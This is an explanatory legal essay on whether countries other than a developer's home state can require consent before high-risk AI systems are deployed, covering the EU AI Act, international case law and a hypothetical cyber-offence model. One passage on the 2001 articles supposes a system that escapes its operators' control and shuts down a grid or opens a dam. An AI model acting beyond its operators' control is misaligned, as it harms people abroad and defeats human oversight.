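# Requiring permission from other countries before high-risk AI systems are deployed

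## Who could be asked for permission, and how AI systems cross borders

Companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, build most of the advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems used around the world. Governments mostly regulate these systems only within their own territory. Under a rule requiring permission from other countries, a developer would also need the agreement of governments abroad, or of the people the system could harm, before putting a risky system into use. Treaties already work this way for some hazardous chemicals. Few such rules exist for AI, though its harms cross borders easily, sometimes without anyone acting in bad faith. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes cancer-detection software that was trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnoses patients elsewhere because the training data lacked their skin tones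 and patterns of disease.

Three kinds of state have a stake in a high-risk AI system. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer. A receiving state is any country where the developer sells or offers the system, or where people use it. An affected state is any country that the system may harm, whether or not anyone offers it there. One country can be all three, as the United States often is for American models. The hard case is a country that is only an affected state, because it may have no customer, importer or local office to send an order to.

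Suppose a company in country A builds a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and sells access to customers in country B. Someone in B then uses the model to attack hospitals in country C, where the company has never done business. A is the home state, B is the receiving state and C is the affected state.

Something similar worried European officials in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme named Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. In a simulated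 attack on a corporate network, Mythos completed an average of 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only model ever to finish the attack. The institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Because defenders can use the same skill, country C might want its hospitals to have the model as much as it wants to keep it from attackers.

### Deployment and authorisation

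Deployment means putting a system into use, whether inside the developer's own company, for selected customers or for the public. This covers more than the events that usually trigger legal duties. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, has two triggers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system or model on the EU market. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for first use, or the maker's own use of it, in the EU. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before either event, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* page shows. If the company in country A runs its model only for its own engineers at home, it has deployed the model but has so far done nothing that European law regulates. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the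 research exclusion even for Project Glasswing, where dozens of outside organisations had the model.

Authorisation is a decision by a body with legal power, and deploying without it is unlawful. Many official procedures look similar, but developers can legally deploy without them. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Foreign governments have no role in the procedure.

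### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Some laws classify AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by listed EU product laws that require a check by an outside body. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, which establishes who someone is by comparing a face or other trait with a database. It excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*. A camera network that searches a crowd for suspects would therefore be high-risk, while a passport gate that matches one traveller to one photograph would not, even though both could use the same face-matching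 software.

Makers can also exempt a system from Annex III if they judge that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The maker records its reasoning, registers the system and gives its documentation to a national authority on request. The high-risk rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page.

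The other meaning concerns what a model can do, whoever uses it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as hacking on a catastrophic scale. They chose the word "could" because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a rule that requires proof of them may come too late. They discussed licences for deployment, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

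Later definitions are more precise, but they disagree. The AI Act keeps the label "high-risk" for listed uses and applies "systemic risk" to general-purpose models, meaning risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as the most advanced models improve. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available on a Future of Life Institute page, is part of a voluntary EU code for complying with the Act. Its lead drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties and warned that the computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyber offence, including the automated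 discovery of software flaws; and manipulation of large populations or key decision-makers. The White House order covers only hacking. Its threshold is based on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it, so a foreign government cannot simply look up the threshold.

Whom it makes sense to ask depends partly on how a law defines "high-risk". A receiving state is well placed to judge a listed use, because the use happens within its borders, in police forces and clinics that it knows. A capability goes wherever the model goes, and has to be judged before anyone knows who the users will be. The company in country A could truthfully assure country B that no customer there plans a listed use, even though its model could break into a hospital's computers in country C.

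### Four routes across a border

Customers usually access the strongest models remotely. The model stays on servers the company controls, and a user in country B sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The company can cut off this access at once, and its home state can order it to do so. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred all foreign nationals from two models, and the company had to disable both for everyone. Country B can forbid sales on its territory and order network operators to block the service, though some users will evade the block by connecting through a third country. If the servers are in yet another country, the authorities there have jurisdiction over the machines. Country C has no authority over the company, the servers or country B's networks.

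Once a model's weights have been published, no government can recall the copies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. Before publication, the company can decide not to release the weights, and its home state can forbid their release if its law allows. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but the weights stayed freely available for download. CEPS proposes legal duties for platforms that host such files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These duties might slow the spread of a new model, but they would do less about copies on mirror sites and file-sharing networks, which CEPS itself gives as the reason a ban is so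 hard to enforce.

AI also travels as a component in a product, such as the software that steers a car or reads a scan inside a medical device. The receiving state already has ways to control imported goods. Customs officers can hold them, a regulator can refuse approval, and an importer within the country is responsible for the sale. The AI Act defines roles for importers and distributors for this reason. Control is strongest when the product arrives, since the maker may later change the software through an online update. The Act addresses such changes through the concept of a "substantial modification", a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A product may also depend on a general-purpose model on a server abroad, in which case an important part of the device that country B approved is outside its territory.

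Lastly, a system can reach a country through its effects alone, as in the attack on C's hospitals. C has no sale or import to refuse in this case, but it can repair and isolate its hospital networks, filter hostile traffic, protest to A and B, and prosecute the attacker if it can find and arrest them.

The EU's AI Act covers providers and users in other countries when a system's output is used in the EU. CMS considers it unclear whether this clause covers a model that is blocked for European customers but used to hack computers in Europe. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that duties for models begin only when a company places the model on the European market. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because the clause on output mentions AI systems, while the clause covering makers of general-purpose models depends on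 the EU market. If CEPA is right, a company can avoid the duties on its model by blocking European users, but this would not protect Europeans from people elsewhere who use the model against them.

### From being told to being able to refuse

If country C had some standing, it might at least have a right to be told by the company or country A what the model can do and when it will launch. A right to be consulted would also let C reply and require whoever decides to consider the reply. A power to set conditions would let C require the company to verify its customers' identities, for example, or to give C's hospitals early access so that they can repair their software. A power to refuse, or veto, would make deployment without C's consent unlawful. A power to withdraw approval later would let C reopen the question when new evidence appears.

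Authorities can often pull a product from sale even if it never needed their approval. The AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal", which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from "recall", which takes a system already with its users out of service. Either can work for a system that is accessed remotely or supplied as a product, but it is too late for both once a model's weights have been published.

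In ordinary speech, "sign-off" can mean any of these powers. An official who says that a foreign agency signed off on a model may mean that the agency read a report, ran tests for a month, negotiated safeguards or held a veto. The agency's silence could have stopped the launch only if it held a veto. Even formal commitments may require little. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must describe whether government input affects its decisions to proceed and, if so, by what process, but it may answer that such input has no effect.

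The dealings over Mythos in 2026 stayed near the bottom of this scale. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that April. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British institute had tested it, and the UK's AI minister said it had acted on the findings. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, later obtained access and then lost it through the American order, while some companies kept theirs. By 10 September, after negotiating access with Anthropic, ENISA was testing a newer version, Mythos 5, which approved partners had been using since June, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests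 Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). An agency that tests a model with the developer's consent, months after others began using it, learns something useful, but it has not given permission for the model's deployment.

European politicians were mostly asking for more access to Mythos, and rarely for the power to keep it out. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a member of the European Parliament, objected to Washington deciding which models Europe may see. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. A government that needs the model for its own defence cannot easily threaten to refuse it, and country C would have the same difficulty.

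### Who can say no

Somebody might stop the company in country A at several points. When it first runs the model internally, can anyone outside A object, or even find out? When it then offers the model to a few selected customers, does that count as deployment, and under whose law? When it opens sales in country B, must B itself approve the model, or may it rely on tests done in A? Can A forbid the sale even if B wants it? If the company publishes the weights, whose consent would it have needed beforehand? At which of these points, if any, do country C, its hospitals or their patients have a say?

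Seven layers of permission could bear on those questions. Some exist only for other goods, and one exists only on paper.

| Layer | Who decides | Legal basis | Does it operate today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General international law | States, through diplomacy or courts | Customary duties concerning harm across borders | Yes in general form, with no procedure specific to AI |
| Approval by the country of use | The receiving state's regulators, sometimes relying on the maker's own assessment | National or EU law on products and AI | In part; the EU's high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
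| Recognition of another country's approval | The receiving state, relying on a foreign body's tests | Mutual recognition agreements | For some ordinary products; not for frontier models |
| Export control | The home state | Export-control statutes | Yes |
| Consent treaties | The importing state | Treaties on particular hazardous goods | For certain chemicals and wastes, among others; not for AI |
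| Consent of affected people | Communities or individuals | Human-rights and indigenous-rights instruments, some national laws | In some fields; no general right over AI deployment |
| International authorising body | The body's member states or its staff | A treaty that states have yet to conclude | No |

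## Whether international law already requires the consent of affected states

General international law binds every country, including those that have signed no treaty on AI. Much of it is custom, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Custom does not require country A to obtain country C's consent before A's company releases the hacking model. If it did, C could insist on being asked without having a treaty or being one of the company's customers. Custom does require A to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states, and sometimes to warn those states and hear their objections, though lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to AI.

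### The freedom to permit and the duty to prevent harm

The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, France protested that no rule of international law gave Turkey the power to do so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled in 1927 that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. France therefore had to find a rule that forbade the prosecution, and it could not. Lawyers have generalised the judgment, some say too far, into a default that a state may permit an activity on its territory unless a rule forbids it. Under that default, a state can let its company deploy a model without asking any other state.

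The main limit on this freedom comes from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada. Its sulphur dioxide drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such damage in another state, where the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice (2025), in its advisory opinion on climate change, treats this award as the first recognition of the duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. Canada was held responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal let the plant keep operating under emission limits.

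The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. A state, the Court said, must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. To hold A responsible for the AI attack on its hospitals, C would likewise have to prove what A knew, or ought to have known, and what A failed to do about it, but not that A's government had any part in the attack.

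Lawyers call the resulting standard due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to guarantee success. If state A has a competent regulator that tests dangerous models and acts on the results, A may not have broken any rule even if criminals misuse a model.

### A procedure without a veto

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of experts that drafts and codifies international law for the United Nations, turned the duty of prevention into a procedure in its 19 articles on transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the topic when it finished them, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous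 activities*, last updated in July 2015, listed no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate customary international law, and the extent to which the detailed steps do so is debatable.

The International Law Commission's Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities place most duties on the "state of origin", where the activity takes place. If a developer works in its home country, that country is the state of origin. If the company runs its model on servers in another country, that country may also be a state of origin, in which case both must fulfil these duties.

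Suppose A is considering a chemical plant from which toxic gas could drift into C, the kind of activity the Commission had in mind. A must first require the operator to get A's authorisation for the plant, and again for any major change to it. Before deciding, A needs an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. The operator may write this assessment, but A must choose an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

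If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, A must notify C and send it the technical information behind the finding. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. A low probability of disaster also counts as such a risk. A must then wait up to six months for C's reply before it decides.

Either country can then ask for consultations, and the two must agree on a reasonable time frame. They look for an equitable balance between the risk to C and the plant's value to A, taking into account what prevention would cost, whether C would share that cost, whether the plant could go elsewhere and how strictly C regulates similar plants. A must negotiate in good faith and cannot treat the talks as a formality. If they fail, A may still authorise the plant, provided it takes C's interests into account. The Commission explains in its commentary that C would otherwise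 have, in effect, a veto.

If A never notifies C, C can request notification, with documented grounds for its fear, and A must either comply or explain in writing why it need not. If the explanation does not satisfy C, the two must consult, and during the talks C can ask A to suspend the activity for a reasonable period "where appropriate". This temporary suspension is the closest the articles come to a power to stop an activity. If the two cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can insist on a fact-finding commission, whose report both must consider in good faith but need not follow.

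The drafters also disagreed about what should happen when a state ignores the procedure. Pemmaraju recounts that the first expert in charge, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that failing to take the required steps should not in itself give the affected state a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that wording but would have allowed redress only once harm had occurred. Under the final commentary, a breach could engage the state's responsibility but would not make the activity itself unlawful.

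### What happened when neighbours objected

The Commission based its position on vetoes partly on a dispute over a lake in the Pyrenees. In the 1950s France planned to divert the water of Lake Lanoux over a 789-metre drop to generate electricity. The water normally flowed into the River Carol and on into Spain, and France promised to return the water it diverted, according to International Water Law's *Other Tribunals*. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) sets out Spain's claim that, under an 1866 treaty, France could not begin work without Spain's prior agreement.

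The tribunal ruled against Spain, holding that France had to consult genuinely and give Spanish interests reasonable weight, but did not need Spain's agreement. Requiring another state's consent would restrict a state's sovereignty over its territory so heavily that the tribunal would have accepted such a rule only on clear evidence, and it found none. Spain still obtained a binding commitment in the later *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which required the French electricity company to return a quantity of water equal to the natural flow it diverted.

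The *Pulp Mills* case shows what a state risks if it fails to notify and consult its neighbour. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required it first to inform a joint river commission, then to notify Argentina and negotiate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had broken these procedural duties, but it did not find that Uruguay had broken its duties to protect the river. The Court refused Argentina's request to have the working mill dismantled, and held that declaring the breach was remedy enough. It also held that once the treaty's negotiation period had ended, Uruguay did not have to wait for the Court's judgment before building.

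Argentina had two advantages that C would lack. The 1975 treaty specified who had to notify whom, and it gave the Court jurisdiction. The Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its authority in some form.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice returned to the duty of prevention in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight as statements of the law. The Court applied the duty to the climate system, where damage comes from many sources and it is hard to tell which country caused which part. It rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. The Court also said that states must regulate private operators and may not disregard plausible indications of risk merely because the science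 is incomplete.

The Court was cautious about notification and consultation, finding that due diligence "sometimes" includes a duty to notify other states and consult them in good faith. The duty arises when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and states need to notify and consult each other to work out how to prevent it. The Court considered consultation particularly warranted where an activity significantly affects collective efforts against climate change, or where other states need information to cooperate. Foster notes in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that courts have also treated notification and consultation as a separate requirement of customary law. On either view, the affected state is entitled only to information and consultation.

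Under the opinion, states also have a duty to cooperate. They need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts towards suitable forms of collective action. Applied to AI, this duty would make it hard for A to refuse all discussion of a shared danger, but A could still reject any particular agreement, including one that gave C a veto. The Court was writing about the environment, so a lawyer for C would first have to explain why the same duties should extend to software.

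### Do the 2001 articles cover AI?

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this wording to exclude harm from monetary or social policy. Under its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality without an intervening policy decision. For example, the articles cover the danger that stockpiled weapons will explode in storage, but not the danger that someone will decide to use them.

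A cyberattack fits this test badly. Patients in C's hospitals may die, which is harm to persons on any definition, but the harm reaches them because an attacker in B chose to use the model. The model on its server is much like the stockpiled weapon. C could reply that a criminal's choice is not a "policy decision", and that the Commission was thinking of governments. But the model is dangerous because it is good at finding flaws, and that is hard to call a physical quality.

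Whether the articles cover a pathogen designed with AI depends on which activity C complains about. They clearly cover a laboratory that makes or stores a dangerous virus, since an accidental leak would spread disease by natural processes. The company whose model helped with the design is less directly connected to the harm, because someone else had to decide to make the virus. If the company ran an automated laboratory itself, C's case would be much stronger.

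Loss of control, where a system acts in ways its operators cannot stop, comes closer to the explosion in storage, because nobody decides to cause the harm and it arises from merely running the system. If such a system shut down a power grid or opened a dam in C, the damage would be physical. A would answer that the system caused it by sending data, while the commentary describes consequences that follow "in response to a natural law". Either reading is defensible, and the Commission did not address software when it wrote in 2001.

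C could also rely on the rule in *Corfu Channel*, which concerns acts contrary to the rights of other states and has no physical test. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues from general international law that states "arguably" owe a duty of care when they allow AI agents, systems that act without continuous human oversight, to be developed and deployed on their territory. On this view, the duty covers both malfunction and misuse, and protects companies and individuals abroad as well as states. But if C relies on this broader duty, it loses the articles' fixed waiting period and their list of what A must send.

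The procedure would also be hard to apply to a frontier model. A chemical plant threatens a few neighbours, whereas a model that anyone can reach over the internet might harm people in nearly every country, and A would have to decide whom to notify. The Commission suggests passing information through international organisations when many states are involved. A six-month wait for each major version would also be longer than the gap between some of them, since Anthropic's partners began using Mythos 5 about two months after the company announced Mythos Preview. A could withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it shared as much as it could, such as a general description of the danger. That might leave little to send, since even the benchmark in the American order of June 2026 is classified.

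### A duty to regulate catastrophic risk

Some lawyers think international law already requires states to regulate the worst dangers of AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They argue that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm may be irreversible, is a general principle of international law. They also argue that human rights law gives states a duty to protect life from threats, including those that do not come from the state. Together, the principle and this duty would oblige governments to act now, before anyone has settled how likely the catastrophe is.

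The obvious difficulty is the uncertain probability. Druzin and colleagues concede that experts disagree about it and that the exact content of the precautionary principle is still disputed. The climate opinion helps their argument somewhat, since the Court made precaution part of due diligence. But the Court set a stringent standard for climate change because the science there is beyond dispute, and it relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For AI, the UN has only recently created a scientific panel of 40 experts. If that panel reached firm conclusions about a particular danger, governments would find it harder to call the danger speculative.

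Causation is harder to prove for AI than for fumes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company may be clearly liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. In a claim between states, C would also have to connect the damage to something A failed to do. Just Security adds that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while an AI agent's behaviour may be unpredictable. But under the 2001 articles, the test is what a properly informed observer would have known, so A could not avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. Misuse is easy to foresee once a company's own tests show that its model can break into corporate networks.

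State practice is the weakest part of the case. The home states of the leading developers have not acted as if they owed other states a licensing system for AI, and the American testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. The right to life is also a difficult basis for such a duty, because governments owe human rights duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, and C's patients are outside A's. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right on every point, A would only have a duty to regulate, which it could fulfil without asking C's permission.

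The legal case for giving affected states a say is stronger for solar geoengineering than for AI. In one form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. One country might do this alone, and others might suffer effects such as a disrupted monsoon. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty of prevention already applies to the technology, even before it causes damage. The most ambitious reading would require states to give up technologies that cannot be reconciled with the duty, while a more modest one holds that the law mostly assigns responsibility after something goes wrong. Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the duty without material harm.

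Geoengineering with stratospheric particles would clearly meet the test of physical consequences, and satellites could track the particles. Yet its opponents are campaigning for a new non-use agreement, which they would hardly need if customary law already let any affected state refuse. Political opposition has blocked some steps. Switzerland withdrew a proposal on research at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 after African countries resisted it, and a planned research flight in Sweden did not go ahead after indigenous people protested. If customary law gives affected states no veto over particles in the stratosphere, it is unlikely to give them one over the deployment of an AI model.

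### How consent can become binding

The most direct route would be a treaty in which A agrees not to authorise certain models without C's consent. Treaties on hazardous chemicals already give importing states a similar right. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so A would have to accept the restriction voluntarily. After *Lake Lanoux*, C would also want the treaty to require consent explicitly, because a court is unlikely to find a veto in a clause that mentions only consultation.

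A contract could work if C has something the company wants, such as a large government order or a site for a data centre. In return, C might get early access for its hospitals, or a promise that the company will not release a model's weights without C's approval. But the company's home state can override a promise of access, as happened when the American order cut off the EU cybersecurity agency's use of Mythos.

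A receiving state's domestic law can also make consent compulsory, since B may forbid the company to sell the model there without authorisation. C can legislate too, and the *Lotus* judgment supports this. In that case Turkey, the affected state, won the right to prosecute for what had happened to its ship. C could make it a crime to attack its hospitals from abroad, and perhaps to knowingly supply the means. Under the same judgment, however, a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory without permission. C would therefore have to wait until a suspect or some of the company's assets came within its reach, or ask A for help.

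Finally, the UN Security Council could impose a consent requirement on every country. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out. In 2004 it used this power to make every state ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a general rule about dangerous AI is legally conceivable. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, could each block it. Just Security describes the Council as often paralysed even on more familiar matters.

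### What country C can do

Suppose C hears about the hacking model a month before its release. It can write to A, explain with evidence why C's hospitals are at risk, and ask for an assessment, the relevant technical information, consultations and a short suspension while they talk. A could reasonably argue that the 2001 articles do not cover software. Refusing to discuss the danger at all would be harder to defend, given *Corfu Channel* and the duty of care that followed from it. If A listens in good faith, imposes sensible safeguards and lets the release go ahead, C has probably received everything customary international law entitles it to.

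After the attack, C can claim that A knew what the model could do and failed to act. C could make a similar claim against B if B knew the attacker was operating from its territory and did nothing. C would need evidence of what each government knew, much of it probably secret, and a court with jurisdiction over them. Compensation is possible in principle, but it would come years after the damage to the hospitals.

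C can therefore best use its legal position by asking early for things A can grant without giving up much. If A told C a few weeks before release which flaws the model can find, C's hospitals could repair their systems. A is far more likely to agree to that than to give C control over the launch.

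## Permission from the country where the system is used

Country B, where the company wants to sell its hacking model, is in a much stronger legal position than country C. A state decides what companies may sell on its territory, and it can enforce that decision against importers, customers, local offices and bank accounts without asking any other government. B needs only a statute that makes unauthorised sale unlawful, whereas C would have to prove under customary law that A failed in a duty. This is the firmest legal basis for outside permission, but the permission covers only B's own market.

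The EU's AI Act is the most detailed use of this power so far, but it requires an outside body to approve only some high-risk systems before sale, and it does not require anyone to approve frontier models.

### A face-search system enters the EU

Suppose a company in Ohio with no European office makes software that searches recorded video for the faces of wanted people, and a police force in an EU country wants to buy it. The EU AI Act still applies, because it covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

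The Act would still apply if the company kept the software in Ohio and sent the police only a list of matches, because the Act has a clause on output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 22*, the clause is meant to stop European customers from avoiding the law by contracting high-risk work out to other countries. The recital makes an exception for foreign public authorities that cooperate with European police under an agreement with adequate safeguards, so an American police agency that ran the same search for its European colleagues might fall outside the Act. Purely military systems are also outside it.

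If the software searched live video for faces instead, the Act would ban police from using it in public places, apart from narrow exceptions such as looking for abduction victims. A ban is the simplest way for a receiving state to refuse a system, because no official has to examine each product. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as the law firm Cooley explains.

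For recorded video, the company first appoints an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps them for ten years and answers questions from the authorities. If it concludes that the company is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the authorities why. This gives European officials a contact in their own jurisdiction, which country C lacked.

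The company must also compile a technical file describing the risks it has identified and how it has reduced them, the training data, the system's accuracy and security, and how people will supervise it. For face searches, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats that as disproportionate for police work.

After the conformity assessment, the company signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, attaches the CE marking found on many European products and registers the system in an EU database. Police systems go into a section that the public cannot see. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* notes that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. For most searches of recorded video for a suspect, the police must also request approval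 from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

### Who checks the system before sale

The conformity assessment is the only step at which someone outside the company might refuse approval. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| High-risk system | Who checks it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose maker has fully applied the official technical standards | The maker, unless it prefers a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
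| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum service | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III systems for infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Normally the notified body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

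A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants or scoring exams checks for itself whether the software complies with the Act. No authority has to approve most stand-alone systems before they are sold, although the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page describes the Act as regulating the "authorisation" of AI systems. National authorities can inspect the documents later and order a system off the market.

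The Ohio company may check its own software if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the law. If the standards do not exist, or the company does not follow them, an outside body must examine the system. For police software, that body is a public authority, often the national data protection regulator. This is authorisation in the full sense, because the company cannot lawfully sell the system without the authority's certificate.

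Outside police and migration work, the maker can choose any notified body in the EU, and one certificate lets it sell the system in all 27 member states. A body in Portugal could approve a system for airports in Poland without asking any Polish official. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the conformity assessment, with some exceptions, when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

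An approval also lapses when the maker changes the system substantially. If a system keeps learning after sale, the maker can describe the expected changes in advance. The version of the Act on SpringLex (2024) exempts these planned changes from a new assessment, so a notified body may approve a range of behaviour it has not yet seen.

### Why the high-risk rules start late

These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year postponement of the Act. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that a Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause. In November the Commission itself proposed a delay, and the EU's legislators agreed to one the following summer.

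The official reasons, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are that the standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. For biometric systems, the delays compound each other because a maker without standards has to go to a notified body, and a country without the necessary arrangements has none to offer. Company lobbying may have helped, but a government cannot sensibly require approval before there are assessors to give it.

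The delay also lets more systems onto the market unchecked. Systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly, and makers can keep selling units of the same model, according to Cooley. If the Ohio company sells its software to the police in 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, because a separate deadline covers older systems for public authorities.

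### Frontier models need no approval

A frontier model goes through none of this. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, often while training is still under way. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the voluntary code must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the day of launch, or up to 15 working days later if they first supply an interim version, but they can launch without waiting for an answer.

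In the EU, the developer of an advanced model arranges the model's evaluation and decides whether the results allow a launch. Officials sometimes describe this in words that suggest a stricter requirement. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that developers' advanced models must undergo evaluation before reaching the EU market.

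The European Commission's powers to intervene apply from 2 August 2026. It usually begins with informal talks, its first choice according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can then send a formal request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

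Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

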